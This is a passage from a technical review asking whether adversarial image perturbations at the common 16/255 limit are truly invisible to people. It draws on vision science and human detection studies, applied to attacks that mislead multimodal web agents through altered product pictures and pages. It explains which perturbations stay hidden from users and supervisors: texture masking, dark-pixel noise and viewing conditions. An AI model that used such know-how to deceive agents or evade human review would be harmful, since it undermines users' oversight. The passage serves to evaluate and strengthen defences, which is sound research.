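A standard limit also makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever limit makes their results look best. An attack that needs 40/255 to work will look weak beside one that works at 16/255, and its designers will have to explain the difference. Without a standard, they could simply call 40/255 small. A different standard, such as 12/255, would have the same benefit.

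The same scale can be used to compare defences with attacks. Han and colleagues added random noise to every product picture on a page to defend against the WebMirage attack. Noise of up to 8/255 lowered the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 81.4%. Noise of up to 16/255, equal to the attacker's own limit, cut the success rate by about half, to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of the tasks it had handled correctly on clean pages.

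However, comparisons between attacks with the same epsilon aren't always fair. Han and colleagues tested their attack on pictures that filled 2%, 5% and 10% of the screenshot, with the same epsilon limit. Average success rose from 62.8% at the smallest size to 97.4% at the largest. An attacker who may alter the entire screen at 16/255, as in *WebInject*, can change far more pixels than one who may alter only a thumbnail at 16/255. Papers should therefore report the altered area as well as epsilon so that readers can compare them.

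The convention causes trouble mainly when researchers cite it as a finding about people. Each paper that uses 16/255 makes the value seem better established, and later authors can truthfully say that many others treat it as stealthy, but copying the number adds no evidence about what viewers notice. Wang and colleagues could have kept 16/255 to compare their attack with others and still tested separately whether users of a given monitor notice the altered page.

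## What vision science predicts about small pixel changes

Vision scientists have spent decades measuring detection thresholds for patterns simpler than adversarial perturbations, mostly gratings, which are regular stripes on an even background. The papers behind the 16/255 limit did not measure a threshold for perturbations, but combining the vision science results with the formula that converts stored colour values into light gives a rough prediction of when a person should be able to see a perturbation on a given screen.

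### From stored values to light

A screen does not emit light in proportion to the stored values. Webpages normally use the sRGB standard, which follows a curve. W3C's *Technique G18*, a page of guidance on making web text readable, gives the formula for luminance, the amount of light a colour emits, weighted by how strongly the eye responds to it. Divide each stored value by 255 to get C, then convert it:

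light = C / 12.92 if C is at most 0.04045, otherwise ((C + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

The luminance, on a scale where white is 1, is a weighted sum of the three results:

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

For a white pixel lowered by 16 steps, C is 239/255, or 0.937. Adding 0.055 and dividing by 1.055 gives 0.9405, and raising this to the power 2.4 gives 0.863. The pixel emits 13.7% less light, although its stored values fell by only 6.3%.

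The visibility of a pattern depends mainly on its contrast, the difference in light between neighbouring areas relative to their overall brightness. For stripes or a checkerboard, vision scientists usually calculate it from the lightest and darkest luminance:

contrast = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

| Steps below white | Stored value | Luminance lost | Contrast of a pattern alternating with white |
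|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 251 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 247 | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 239 | 13.7% | 7.3% |
| 32 | 223 | 26.2% | 15.1% |

Grey areas allow much stronger patterns than white ones. At 16/255, a grey pixel at 128 can darken to 112 or brighten to 144, and the sRGB curve makes each step a larger share of the existing light than it would be on white. The contrast can reach 27%, more than three times the maximum on white.

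The three colours also contribute very unequally to luminance. Lowering only the green value of a white pixel by 16 steps cuts its luminance by 9.8%, while lowering only the blue value cuts it by 1.0%, even though both changes have the same epsilon.

### Fine grain and coarse blotches

People need much more contrast to see a very fine pattern than a moderately coarse one. Fineness is measured by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the viewer's visual field. At a distance of 60 cm, one degree covers about 1 cm of the screen, and a 27-inch 4K monitor has about 67 pixels across that width. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel needs two pixels per cycle, so it has about 34 cycles per degree, while one that alternates every eight pixels has about 4.

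The contrast sensitivity function gives the smallest contrast that people can detect at each spatial frequency. Sensitivity is 1 divided by this threshold, so a threshold of 2% means a sensitivity of 50. According to *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle*, sensitivity typically peaks at middle frequencies and falls at lower and higher ones.

Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured how fine a pattern people can see on a modern monitor. They put a 27-inch 4K screen on rails in a dark room and moved it towards or away from 18 viewers, which changed how fine the pattern appeared without resampling it. In each trial, the viewer briefly saw a striped patch and a blank display, one after the other, and had to say which had the stripes. The typical limit for black and white stripes was 94 pixels per degree, well above the 60 that display makers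 often treat as sufficient. Black text on white gave a similar limit. So at 67 pixels per degree, most people can see single-pixel detail if its contrast is high enough.

Their fitted curve also gives thresholds for weaker patterns:

log₁₀(sensitivity) = 2.135 − 0.04394 × cycles per degree

At 34 cycles per degree the threshold is about 22%. The fine grain that 16/255 allows on white has a contrast of only 7.3%, so the curve predicts that people won't see it. This prediction relies on the model, because the viewers only saw black and white stripes close to full contrast. *A Psychophysically Oriented Saliency Map Prediction Model* (2020), which predicts where people look in a picture, uses an older sensitivity function whose parameters imply a threshold of about 30%, also above the grain's 7.3%.

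The formula from the resolution experiment applies only to fine patterns, above roughly 10 cycles per degree. For the coarser pattern, at 4 cycles per degree, the older function gives a threshold of about 0.5%. An alternation of 16 steps on white has about fourteen times that contrast. Even 4 steps, with a contrast of 1.8%, should be visible. On a white page, an epsilon of 16/255 can therefore be invisible as single-pixel grain but plainly visible as eight-pixel blotches.

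Even the smallest limits may allow visible changes if the changes are coarse. Carlini and Wagner described changes to the lowest bit of each pixel as impossible to detect visually. But a flat grey of 128 next to one of 129 has a contrast of 0.8%, which is above the coarse threshold if the two shades form blotches of the size that threshold applies to. Their claim is more plausible for scattered changes in a photograph.

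Real perturbations are less regular than a perfect checkerboard or a set of even blotches. Suppose an attack lowers a random half of the pixels on a white page by 16 steps. Some areas will contain more darkened pixels than others, so the average brightness will vary slightly across the page. Between squares of 8 × 8 pixels, it typically varies by about 0.9% of the page's brightness if the three colours change together, and about 0.7% if they change independently. Both figures are close to the visibility threshold for regular blotches of this size. The comparison is inexact because random mottling is not a grating, but fine-grained changes may still make the page look faintly uneven.

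### Distance, pixel density and zoom

The prediction is sensitive to viewing conditions. The table shows predictions for a pattern that alternates from one image pixel to the next, calculated from the curve fitted in the resolution experiment. When the browser enlarges an image, each image pixel covers more than one screen pixel, which makes the pattern coarser.

| Screen and distance | Image pixels per degree | Cycles per degree | Contrast threshold |
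|---|---|---|---|
| 27-inch 4K, 80 cm | 90 | 45 | 69% |
| 15.3-inch laptop, 2880 × 1864, 50 cm | 77 | 39 | 36% |
| 27-inch 4K, 60 cm | 67 | 34 | 22% |
| 27-inch 4K, 40 cm | 45 | 22 | 7% |
| 27-inch 4K, 60 cm, image at 150% | 45 | 22 | 7% |
| 24-inch 1920 × 1080, 60 cm | 38 | 19 | 5% |
| 27-inch 4K, 60 cm, image at 200% | 34 | 17 | 4% |
| 1280 × 720 screenshot filling a 27-inch screen, 60 cm | 22 | 11 | 2% |

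At 16/255 on white, the pattern has a contrast of 7.3% and stays far below the threshold on the first three screens. It reaches the threshold when the viewer leans in to 40 cm and exceeds it on the ordinary 1920 × 1080 monitor. At 8/255 the contrast is 3.6%, which exceeds the threshold only in the last row. On mid-grey, 16/255 allows a contrast of 27%, which exceeds the threshold even on the 4K monitor at 60 cm.

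These figures are less precise than they look in the table. Browsers often smooth an image when they enlarge it, which lowers the contrast between neighbouring pixels. People also see less contrast at short distances because their eyes focus less accurately there, an effect the formula leaves out. Still, invisible grain may become easy to see when a user zooms in on a product photograph, and an attacker can't prevent this.

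Visibility also depends on where the user looks. In the resolution experiment, the limit for black and white stripes fell from 94 pixels per degree at the centre of gaze to about 41 at ten degrees to the side, which is about 11 cm on a screen 60 cm away. At that distance from the point of gaze, single-pixel grain on the 4K monitor is too fine to see, whatever its contrast. A user reading a headline could therefore miss grain in a sidebar picture that they would see if they looked straight at it.

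People's contrast thresholds vary widely. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) comb... contrast measurements from 18 studies into one model, with an average error of 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5 in contrast. In one of those studies, the standard deviation across 16 viewers' thresholds was a similar factor. A perturbation slightly below the average threshold would therefore be visible to many people, which matters on a busy page because only one visitor has to report it.

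### Greying, edges and flicker

Grain on a white page causes a slight greying that is spread broadly across the page. If half the pixels drop by 16 steps, the average luminance falls by 6.8%.

A uniformly grey page might not attract attention, because viewers have no white beside it for comparison. A boundary between altered and untouched white would be much easier to see. The contrast across it is 3.5%, about seven times the threshold for coarse patterns. Although an edge is not a grating, it contains coarse patterns, so people would very probably see it.

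Such boundaries could arise in both kinds of attack. A product photograph often has a white background that blends into the white page. If an attacker perturbs the whole picture, its outline may appear as a faint grey rectangle, even if the grain itself is invisible. *WebInject* restricts its perturbation to the area that several monitors share, so on a larger monitor the altered area may end partway across a blank margin. Fading the perturbation out near the edge would make the boundary less visible but give the attacker fewer pixels to work with.

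Someone who switches back and forth between a clean copy and the altered page would see the average brightness change. *elaTCSF* (2025), a model of visible flicker on displays, extends an earlier formula for how sensitive people are to flicker at different rates. With the published constants, the earlier formula gives a contrast threshold of about 0.6% for light that flickers eight times a second. The switch from white to grain has an average contrast of 3.5%, so rapid switching should make the whole page blink visibly. A site owner could compare the pages this way, but an ordinary visitor sees at most one change, and only if the browser draws the clean page before the attacker's script alters it. The formula describes steady flicker and can't predict whether people would notice a single change.

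### Changes in colour

A perturbation can also change the colour of neighbouring pixels while keeping their luminance nearly equal. In the resolution experiment, the typical limit was 89 pixels per degree for red-green stripes but only 53 for yellow-violet ones. At 67 pixels per degree, most viewers would therefore miss pixels alternating between yellow and violet, even at high contrast. An attack that changed only blue values would produce nearly the same pattern, because blue contributes little to luminance.

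An attack that moves red and green in opposite directions might be more visible than the luminance formula predicts. The red-green stripes in the experiment had a contrast of 13.5%, as measured by the response of the eye's colour receptors, compared with 91% for the black and white stripes. Yet people could make out red-green stripes almost as fine as the black and white ones. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that video and image formats are based on the mistaken assumption that people see all colour detail less sharply than light and dark.

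### What flat areas and photographs hide

The thresholds so far assume a uniform background. Texture or edges in the same place as a pixel change raise them, an effect known as masking. *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* reports that viewers needed more contrast to detect a striped target shown with a pattern of 40% contrast than with one of 15%.

A mask also has to be close to the faint pattern. *Masking, crowding, and grouping* reports an experiment in which viewers looked for a striped patch surrounded by eight others. The surrounding patches had a contrast of 60%, but they raised the threshold only when they were within a certain distance of the target. A busy photograph on one side of a page would therefore do little to hide grain in a white margin on the other.

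White space, plain panels and solid buttons mask very little. The high-contrast edges of letters can hide grain right beside them, but not in the gaps between paragraphs. The grating thresholds above should apply fairly well to such empty areas, because vision scientists measured them on equally plain backgrounds.

Photographs hide pixel changes better. *AdvJND* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) uses an existing model that predicts, from local brightness and texture, the smallest change people notice at each point of a picture. The method moves most of the perturbation into areas with a high predicted threshold and cuts what remains in smooth areas to a quarter. In the paper's examples, the usual attacks leave visible noise in skies and plain backgrounds, while the adjusted versions look cleaner but fool the classifier slightly less often.

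Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*. They had noticed that attacks create recognisable patterns in very even regions, so they calculated how varied the grey values are around each pixel and concentrated the changes where the variety was high. A viewing experiment with 35 people supported their approach.

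Concentrating the changes in fewer pixels can make an attack take more rounds. In one example, Göpfert and colleagues reduced the overall strength of the pattern that controls where the changes go from 0.43 to 0.04, where 1 would mean altering every pixel fully. The attack then needed 86 rounds instead of 14. They also note that the pixels still in use change more, which can make the artefacts there more pronounced. An attacker has plenty of suitable pixels in a photograph of a forest but very few on a search page with a logo and one text box.

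Masking also depends on the type of texture. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* found that contrast energy falls as spatial frequency rises in a collection of over 26,000 photographs. Photographs thus contain strong coarse structure and relatively little very fine detail. Since the visual system processes coarse and fine patterns partly in separate channels, a photograph should mask blotches better than single-pixel grain. This most helps an attacker who needs a coarse perturbation, unless the blotches fall on a blurred background or a clear sky.

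Software can combine these effects for a whole picture. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) predicts visible differences between two images or videos, using the castleCSF model for sensitivity. The model multiplies each kind of contrast by the viewer's sensitivity to it, combines the results, and sets the threshold where the total reaches 1. Such a prediction would be more informative about stealth than LPIPS or total variation because it uses measured human thresholds.

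### How resizing may favour coarser patterns

The finest-grained pixel changes are the hardest for people to see, but they may also be the least useful to the attacker. They largely cancel out when the agent's software averages each block of nine screen pixels into one, as in the earlier example of a 4K screenshot shrunk to 1280 × 720.

An attack that backpropagates through this averaging should find a different pattern. All nine pixels affect the model equally and so have the same gradient, and a method that uses only the gradient's sign moves them by equal steps. On a flat area, the perturbation would then form 3 × 3 pixel blocks.

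The finest pattern that survives alternates every three screen pixels, which is about 11 cycles per degree on the 27-inch monitor at 60 cm. At that frequency, the two sensitivity functions give contrast thresholds of about 1.4% and 2.3%. On white, perturbations of 8/255 and 16/255 can reach contrasts of 3.6% and 7.3%, above both thresholds. Under these conditions, a perturbation that uses the full limit would probably be visible on a blank page.

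This is an inference from how averaging works, not a measurement of attacks on web agents. It also depends on the resizing method. If the software keeps only every third pixel, an attacker could change just those pixels, which would leave isolated dots instead of blocks. If the software shrinks the screenshot only slightly, much finer patterns survive.

Research on image classifiers partially supports this inference. *Guessing Smart* (2018) observes that perturbations designed to survive filters and other transformations seem to contain very little fine noise. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) shows that attacks can succeed by changing only the coarse part of an image. Such attacks could still work after the classifier's input has lost its finest detail.

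In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma and Ding (2019) filtered perturbations by spatial frequency and tested them on the leading defences from the 2017 NIPS competition. The filtered attacks did better than unrestricted ones only if they kept the coarse components. They also report that these coarse perturbations are perceptible at 16/255, the competition's upper limit, and question the use of the L-infinity norm for this reason. This fits the calculation above, in which the same epsilon gives very different results for grain and blotches.

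*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) finds that effective perturbations lie mostly in the finer components of the coarse frequency bands, and that combining several bands works better than using one. Perturbations against web agents may have a similar mixture. To find out, researchers would have to measure the spatial frequencies of successful perturbations at the size the user sees.

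### Are changes to dark pixels harder to see?

*MIRAGE*'s dark-pixel noise is based on the premise that people are less sensitive to changes in dark areas, but Dai and colleagues don't cite a viewing experiment for it. The sRGB formula at first seems to support the premise. Raising a black pixel by 16 steps adds only 0.5% of white's luminance, whereas lowering a white pixel by the same amount removes 13.7%.

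But a black pixel emits almost no light, so a small addition can produce a large contrast. The size of that contrast depends mostly on the room's lighting, because light reflected from the screen adds the same amount to black and near-black, which reduces their relative difference. W3C's formula for text contrast adds 0.05 to both luminances, which has the same effect as a reflection equal to 5% of white.

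The table gives the largest contrast that 16/255 allows for four starting values, with different amounts of stray light.

| Original value | Range at 16/255 | No stray light | Stray light 1% of white | Stray light 5% of white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0–16 | 100% | 21% | 5% |
| 40 (dark grey) | 24–56 | 62% | 44% | 20% |
| 128 (mid-grey) | 112–144 | 27% | 25% | 22% |
| 255 (white) | 239–255 | 7% | 7% | 7% |

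In a bright room, changes to black have slightly less contrast than changes to white, as Dai and colleagues would expect. In a dim room, they have about three times as much. Changes to dark grey have more contrast than changes to white in every column, because dark grey pixels can become both lighter and darker. Noise could therefore be hard to hide on a dark-mode page viewed at night.

*MIRAGE* also chooses pixels by how dark they are relative to the rest of the image. The darkest 30% may be nearly black in a night scene but mid-grey in a pale advertisement, where a change of 16/255 can produce strong contrast. A fixed upper limit on brightness would follow the stated reasoning more closely.

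Visibility also depends on people's sensitivity to contrast, which is lower in dark areas. *BiPMAP* (2022), a toolbox for predicting motion artefacts on displays, models peak contrast sensitivity as rising with luminance. According to the research behind castleCSF, a surround of different brightness also reduces sensitivity, partly because bright light scatters inside the eye. A dark advertisement on a white page has such a surround, which favours *MIRAGE*. In a bright room, however, sensitivity on dark grey would have to fall to about a third of its level on white just to cancel the higher contrast.

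The premise is therefore plausible for nearly black pixels on a bright page in a lit room, and doubtful for many others. Dai and colleagues obtained a better LPIPS score with dark pixels, but this doesn't confirm the premise, because the score may have improved only because fewer pixels changed. A fair test would compare changes to the darkest 30% of pixels with changes to an equal number of brighter pixels that have similar texture around them.

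### What the calculations leave out

Threshold experiments make detection as easy as possible. In the resolution experiment, viewers knew what they were looking for and that one of two displays contained it. They saw each pattern three times in a row and learned after each answer whether they were right. Someone booking a hotel does not know there is anything to find, and may overlook a pattern well above the threshold because they are reading the prices.

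Expectation also affects what people report seeing. *Heuristic Vetoing* examines how prior information influences people searching images for a hidden target. In one experiment, 11 untrained viewers tried to detect a striped patch in moving dots, with and without such information. The study concludes that prior information can override what is visible in the image. On a webpage, someone who has heard about attacks on web agents might suspect ordinary compression noise, while a user who trusts the site might ignore grain added by an attacker.

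Other differences work in the opposite direction. The striped patches appeared for half a second, but a page may stay on the screen for minutes. A perturbation can also cover a much larger area than a test pattern, and size affects sensitivity. However, the viewers in the resolution experiment were about 25 years old on average. Contrast sensitivity declines with age, so an older user might see less than they did.

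Detection improves gradually as contrast increases, and the threshold is one point on that curve. Many experiments set it at the contrast where viewers choose correctly between two options 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Viewers still detect some weaker patterns and miss some stronger ones. An average viewer will therefore sometimes notice an attacker's change even when it is just below the threshold.

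## Experiments in which people looked for perturbations in photographs

Several research groups have shown people perturbed photographs and recorded what they noticed. At an epsilon of 8/255, the share of perturbed images that people detected ranged from 27% to more than 80%. The results differ partly because viewers had different tasks, and partly because the raw detection rate depends on how readily people report a perturbation as well as on whether they can see it.

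### Comparing, judging and naming

In a comparison task, viewers see the original and the perturbed image, usually side by side, and say whether they differ or which one contains the perturbation. Detection is easiest in this task because viewers can check one image against the other point by point. A site owner with a stored copy of a page can make the same comparison.

In a single-image task, viewers see one image and say whether it is perturbed. They have to decide whether its grain is unusual for a photograph. Page visitors and advertisement reviewers also see images without the originals, but nobody has told them to look for perturbations.

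A recognition task tests only whether viewers can name what an image shows, which they can often do while plainly seeing the change. In experiments with handwritten digits, people still named about 90% correctly after an attack had switched up to a seventh of the pixels fully on. Some of that work uses epsilon for the share of pixels changed, so an epsilon of 14% there is not a limit on how far each colour value can move.

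### Hits, false alarms and guesses

Suppose a single-image test contains 50 perturbed and 50 clean photographs. Anna says "perturbed" for 30 of the perturbed photographs and 5 of the clean ones, so her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. Ben says it for 45 of the perturbed photographs and 35 of the clean ones, so his rates are 90% and 70%. Ben catches more perturbations, mostly because he says "perturbed" so often, but he gets only 60 of the 100 answers right, while Anna gets 75.

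Vision scientists separate the two effects with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer can't tell perturbed images from clean ones. Anna's d′ is 1.5 and Ben's is 0.8.

The measure also predicts how often viewers would correctly pick the perturbed image when shown it alongside a clean one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Anna would be right about 86% of the time and Ben about 70%. The common threshold of 75% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. These conversions are approximate because they assume that viewers' impressions of clean and perturbed images follow bell curves of equal width.

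### Photographs judged one at a time

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents M-Attack-V2, an attack that computes perturbations on openly available models and uses them against commercial ones. In the paper's first viewing test, participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one. The results are averages over ten groups of users.

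| Epsilon | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Predicted success in choosing between a clean and a perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 | 73% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 | 90% |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates. The paper emphasises that 58% of the perturbed images passed inspection at 16/255, even though participants knew they were looking for perturbations. But participants hardly ever called a clean image perturbed, so they probably said "perturbed" only when they were quite sure. The d′ of 1.9 suggests they could tell perturbed images from clean ones fairly well. At 8/255 the predicted 73% is close to the usual threshold. These answers therefore imply that 8/255 is near the limit of visibility for these images and 16/255 is well above it, although the paper presents them as evidence of stealth.

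Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran a much larger single-image test. They recruited 330 people through the online platform Prolific and showed each of them 50 images of birds, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. These were ten photographs in five versions each: clean, and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, participants saw two example pairs of unperturbed and perturbed images, the first with the perturbation at 8/255 and the second at 1/255.

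People did poorly on the smallest perturbations, but most of the time they recognized that images at 4/255 and above were perturbed. At 8/255 their success rate exceeded 80%. According to the paper's introduction, people could detect attacks "at ε = 4.8" fairly consistently, but this is most likely a misprint for 4 and 8, the two values discussed in the results.

People probably had a low false-alarm rate, meaning that they seldom called clean images perturbed. Redgrave and Czajka report that viewers almost always missed minimally perturbed images, and people who rarely said "perturbed" about a change of one step would hardly have said it often about no change. A hit rate of 80% would mean little if the false-alarm rate were also high. That was a concern because 40 of the 50 images were perturbed, which could have encouraged people to answer "perturbed".

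Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks. They consider small perturbations the greater risk where human operators could spot larger ones. An operator who sees the noise can at least explain the model's mistake.

### Photographs shown in pairs

Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, studied attacks on models that locate a person's joints in a photograph. They showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, always with the original on the left. Participants rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that was not annoying, and 3 if they saw an annoying one.

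| Epsilon | Mean score | Share of ratings that reported a visible difference, as implied by the mean | Shah and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.14 | 7–14% | 1% |
| 2/255 | 1.15 | 8–15% | 1% |
| 4/255 | 1.44 | 22–44% | 17% |
| 8/255 | 1.96 | 48–96% | 48% |
| 16/255 | 2.54 | 77–100% | 78% |
| 32/255 | 2.86 | 93–100% | 98% |

The third column follows from the rating scale. A mean of 1.96 could come from 96% of the ratings being 2 and the rest 1, or from 48% being 3 and the rest 1, so the share of people who saw a difference must lie between 48% and 96%.

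Shah and colleagues instead fitted a bell curve to the scores and calculated the share of the curve above certain scores. They seem to have counted a difference as perceptible only above a score of 2, although a 2 already meant a visible difference. As a result, some of their estimates are lower than the mean scores allow. For example, they estimated about a 25% probability of an annoying difference at 16/255, but the mean score of 2.54 requires at least 54% of the ratings to be 3.

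At 8/255, about half the ratings, and possibly nearly all of them, indicated a visible difference, although the mean below 2 may suggest that the typical viewer saw nothing. The few positive ratings at 1/255 may be equivalent to false alarms. Participants knew which image was altered, and the test included no identical pairs to show how often they would report a difference that wasn't there.

A later study, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), used photographs of faces. It proposes a way for people to alter their own pictures so that others can't train an image generator to imitate them. For each of three epsilons, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs, each with one clean and one perturbed photograph. They could answer "first", "second" or "both images are the same". They were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

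The paper treats 35% as chance because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained a perturbed image, so "both the same" was never correct, and the true chance level depends on how viewers answer when they see no difference. Viewers who said they saw no difference would score 0%, while those who always guessed between the first and second image would score 50%.

*IAP* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which are perturbations confined to one region of an image, on 28 people with a background in machine learning. Participants again saw pairs of one clean and one altered image, and could choose the left image, the right image, "both look clean" or "both look adversarial". With IAP's own patches, they chose correctly only 4.2% of the time, below the 25% that random answers would give. People who see no difference apparently tend to say so when they have the option, so some of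 the 35% in the face study was probably real detection.

The face results can also be given as ranges. If people who can't see the difference are equally likely to pick either image when they guess, the share of real detections equals the share of correct choices minus the share of wrong-image choices. The paper reports only the total share of errors, without separating wrong-image choices from "both the same". Depending on that split, the share of real detections was 0% to 35% at 4/255, 22% to 61% at 8/255, and 77% to 88% at 16/255, where the split makes little difference.

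### How the attack changes the result

In a second test, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to choose the 20 they thought were most perturbed. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed, although all 40 were.

| Attack at 16/255 | Average change per colour value, in steps | Share of its images chosen as perturbed |
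|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 10 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 8 | 30% |

Participants had to choose half the images, so these shares show which attacks were more visible than others, but not how often people detected them. The average would have been 50% even if all four attacks had been ten times as visible.

The paper separately reports the average change in colour values, which explains part of the ranking. The two M-Attack versions stay further below the epsilon limit on average, and people chose them least often. But SSA-CWA changes colour values slightly more than AnyAttack does, and people chose it much less often, so the way the changes are arranged must matter too.

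In *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) looked through a few hundred perturbed photographs themselves and found an even larger difference between two attacks on image classifiers. Perturbations that changed all values by about the same amount became visible at around 15 steps. With an attack that concentrated its changes on the main object, the largest change could reach about 100 steps before the perturbation was slightly visible in almost all images. The researchers call these values rough estimates that depend strongly on the image and the model.

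Göpfert and colleagues tested whether masking helps to hide a perturbation. They made two perturbed versions of each of 80 photographs, one with an ordinary attack and one with the changes confined to varied, textured areas. Each of the 35 participants saw 240 pairs: every original beside itself, beside the ordinary attack's version and beside the texture-guided version. Participants viewed each pair for five seconds and then answered "identical" or "different".

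People almost always said "identical" when the two images were the same. They said it less than half the time when one image had been altered by the ordinary attack, and more than half the time when it had been altered by the texture-guided one. By the paper's own statistical test, participants called the texture-guided pairs identical significantly less often than the truly identical pairs, so they noticed some of the changes. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that people did not perceive the texture-guided images as different from the originals.

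The experiment can't establish a threshold for epsilon, because neither attack had a small limit on how much it could change a photograph. Each continued until the classifier gave the wrong label 99% confidence, so the size of the change varied between photographs. The design suits a comparison of two attacks that achieve the same result, and an attacker also has to choose between such attacks.

*IAP* found a similar contrast when the same participants looked for two kinds of patch. They detected patches from MPGD, an existing method, in 94.5% of pairs, but patches from the paper's own method in only 4.2%. The paper's method chooses the patch's location and shape of change with human perception in mind. Of the participants, 82% were familiar with adversarial examples, but this did not help them find the well-hidden patches.

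### Why 8/255 gives such different results

The four studies that tested several epsilons agree on one point: people detect larger perturbations more often. They disagree about how often.

| Study | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Judge one bird photograph | More than half | Over 80% | Not tested |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Judge one image | Not tested | 27% | 42% |
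| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | Pick the perturbed face in a pair | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| Shah and colleagues | Rate the difference in a pair | 22–44% | 48–96% | 77–100% |

The two single-image studies differ most, with 27% against more than 80% at 8/255. Instructions may explain some of this difference. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants two examples of perturbed images beforehand, so they knew what sort of grain to expect. Göpfert and colleagues remark that people quickly learn to recognise the typical patterns after seeing a number of examples.

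Participants in the bird study also saw each photograph in five versions. Those who had seen the clean version could compare it from memory with the version at 8/255, which made the task easier than judging an unfamiliar image. Because four out of five images were perturbed, viewers may also have become more willing to call an image perturbed. In the M-Attack-V2 test, only half the images were perturbed, and participants were very cautious about calling them so.

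The attacks differed as well. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 changed each colour value by an average of about 6 of the 8 steps allowed. Redgrave and Czajka's perturbations targeted particular image classifiers and may have had a different texture. The subject could matter too, since photographs of birds often have backgrounds of blurred sky or foliage, which would hide little of a perturbation.

The screen could determine whether people see a perturbation at all, and the people recruited online presumably used their own devices. By the earlier formulas, the contrast threshold for single-pixel grain is about 5% on a 1920 × 1080 monitor at 60 cm. On mid-grey, such grain can reach a contrast of 3.4% at 2/255, 6.8% at 4/255 and 13.5% at 8/255. It should therefore become visible between 2/255 and 4/255, which fits the bird study. On a 27-inch 4K monitor without enlargement, the threshold is about 22%,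 so the same grain should be invisible even at 8/255. A study that doesn't control screen and distance averages results from both situations.

The experiments used different methods, so it would be unwise to combine their results into a single threshold. Still, the comparison tasks and the d′ values from the M-Attack-V2 test agree fairly well. In all of them, people begin to detect perturbations reliably near 8/255, and 16/255 is clearly above that point.

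### An expert panel that chose 16/255

One recent result seems to support the customary limit. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote which noise levels were imperceptible. They settled on 16/255 for an attack limited only by epsilon and 64/255 for one that also limited the number of altered pixels.

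This result is hard to compare with the others. A majority can call a level imperceptible even if two of the six experts see the noise. The panel was choosing settings for later tests, so its vote doesn't provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Physical examples also look different from images on a screen.

A better design would record how confident viewers are. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks without a small limit on pixel changes, has each participant rate 106 images, some of them clean, on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". It uses attention checks to identify people who click without looking. Researchers can count only the most confident "modified" answers as detections, then include the less confident ones, and calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each cut-off. They could then fairly compare a group that readily calls images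 modified with a more cautious group. The same procedure would work for perturbations with an epsilon limit.

### Perturbations that influence people

A perturbation may also affect viewers who don't recognise it as noise. Göpfert and colleagues cite an experiment by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in which some perturbations designed to fool models also led people to make worse decisions when they had limited time to look.

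Whether people notice a change is separate from whether it influences them. A viewer might fail every detection task and still be biased towards the wrong name for the object, or see the noise clearly and name the object correctly. Tests that only measure detection would miss the influence of changes that viewers don't notice.

If such an influence carried over to shopping pages, it could help an attacker, because a supervisor who found the altered product slightly more appealing would have less reason to question the agent's choice. This is speculative, since people supervising an agent usually have longer to look, and an effect on hurried decisions about what an image shows may not extend to preferences between products.

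### From photographs to webpages

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is about the size of a large thumbnail in an online shop, so the single-image tests come close to viewing one altered product picture. For such pictures, an epsilon of 16/255 does not reliably hide perturbations from people who are looking for them, and even 8/255 may not.

The participants knew that some images were altered or that they had to find differences, so the figures better reflect what a suspicious reviewer would notice than what an ordinary shopper would.

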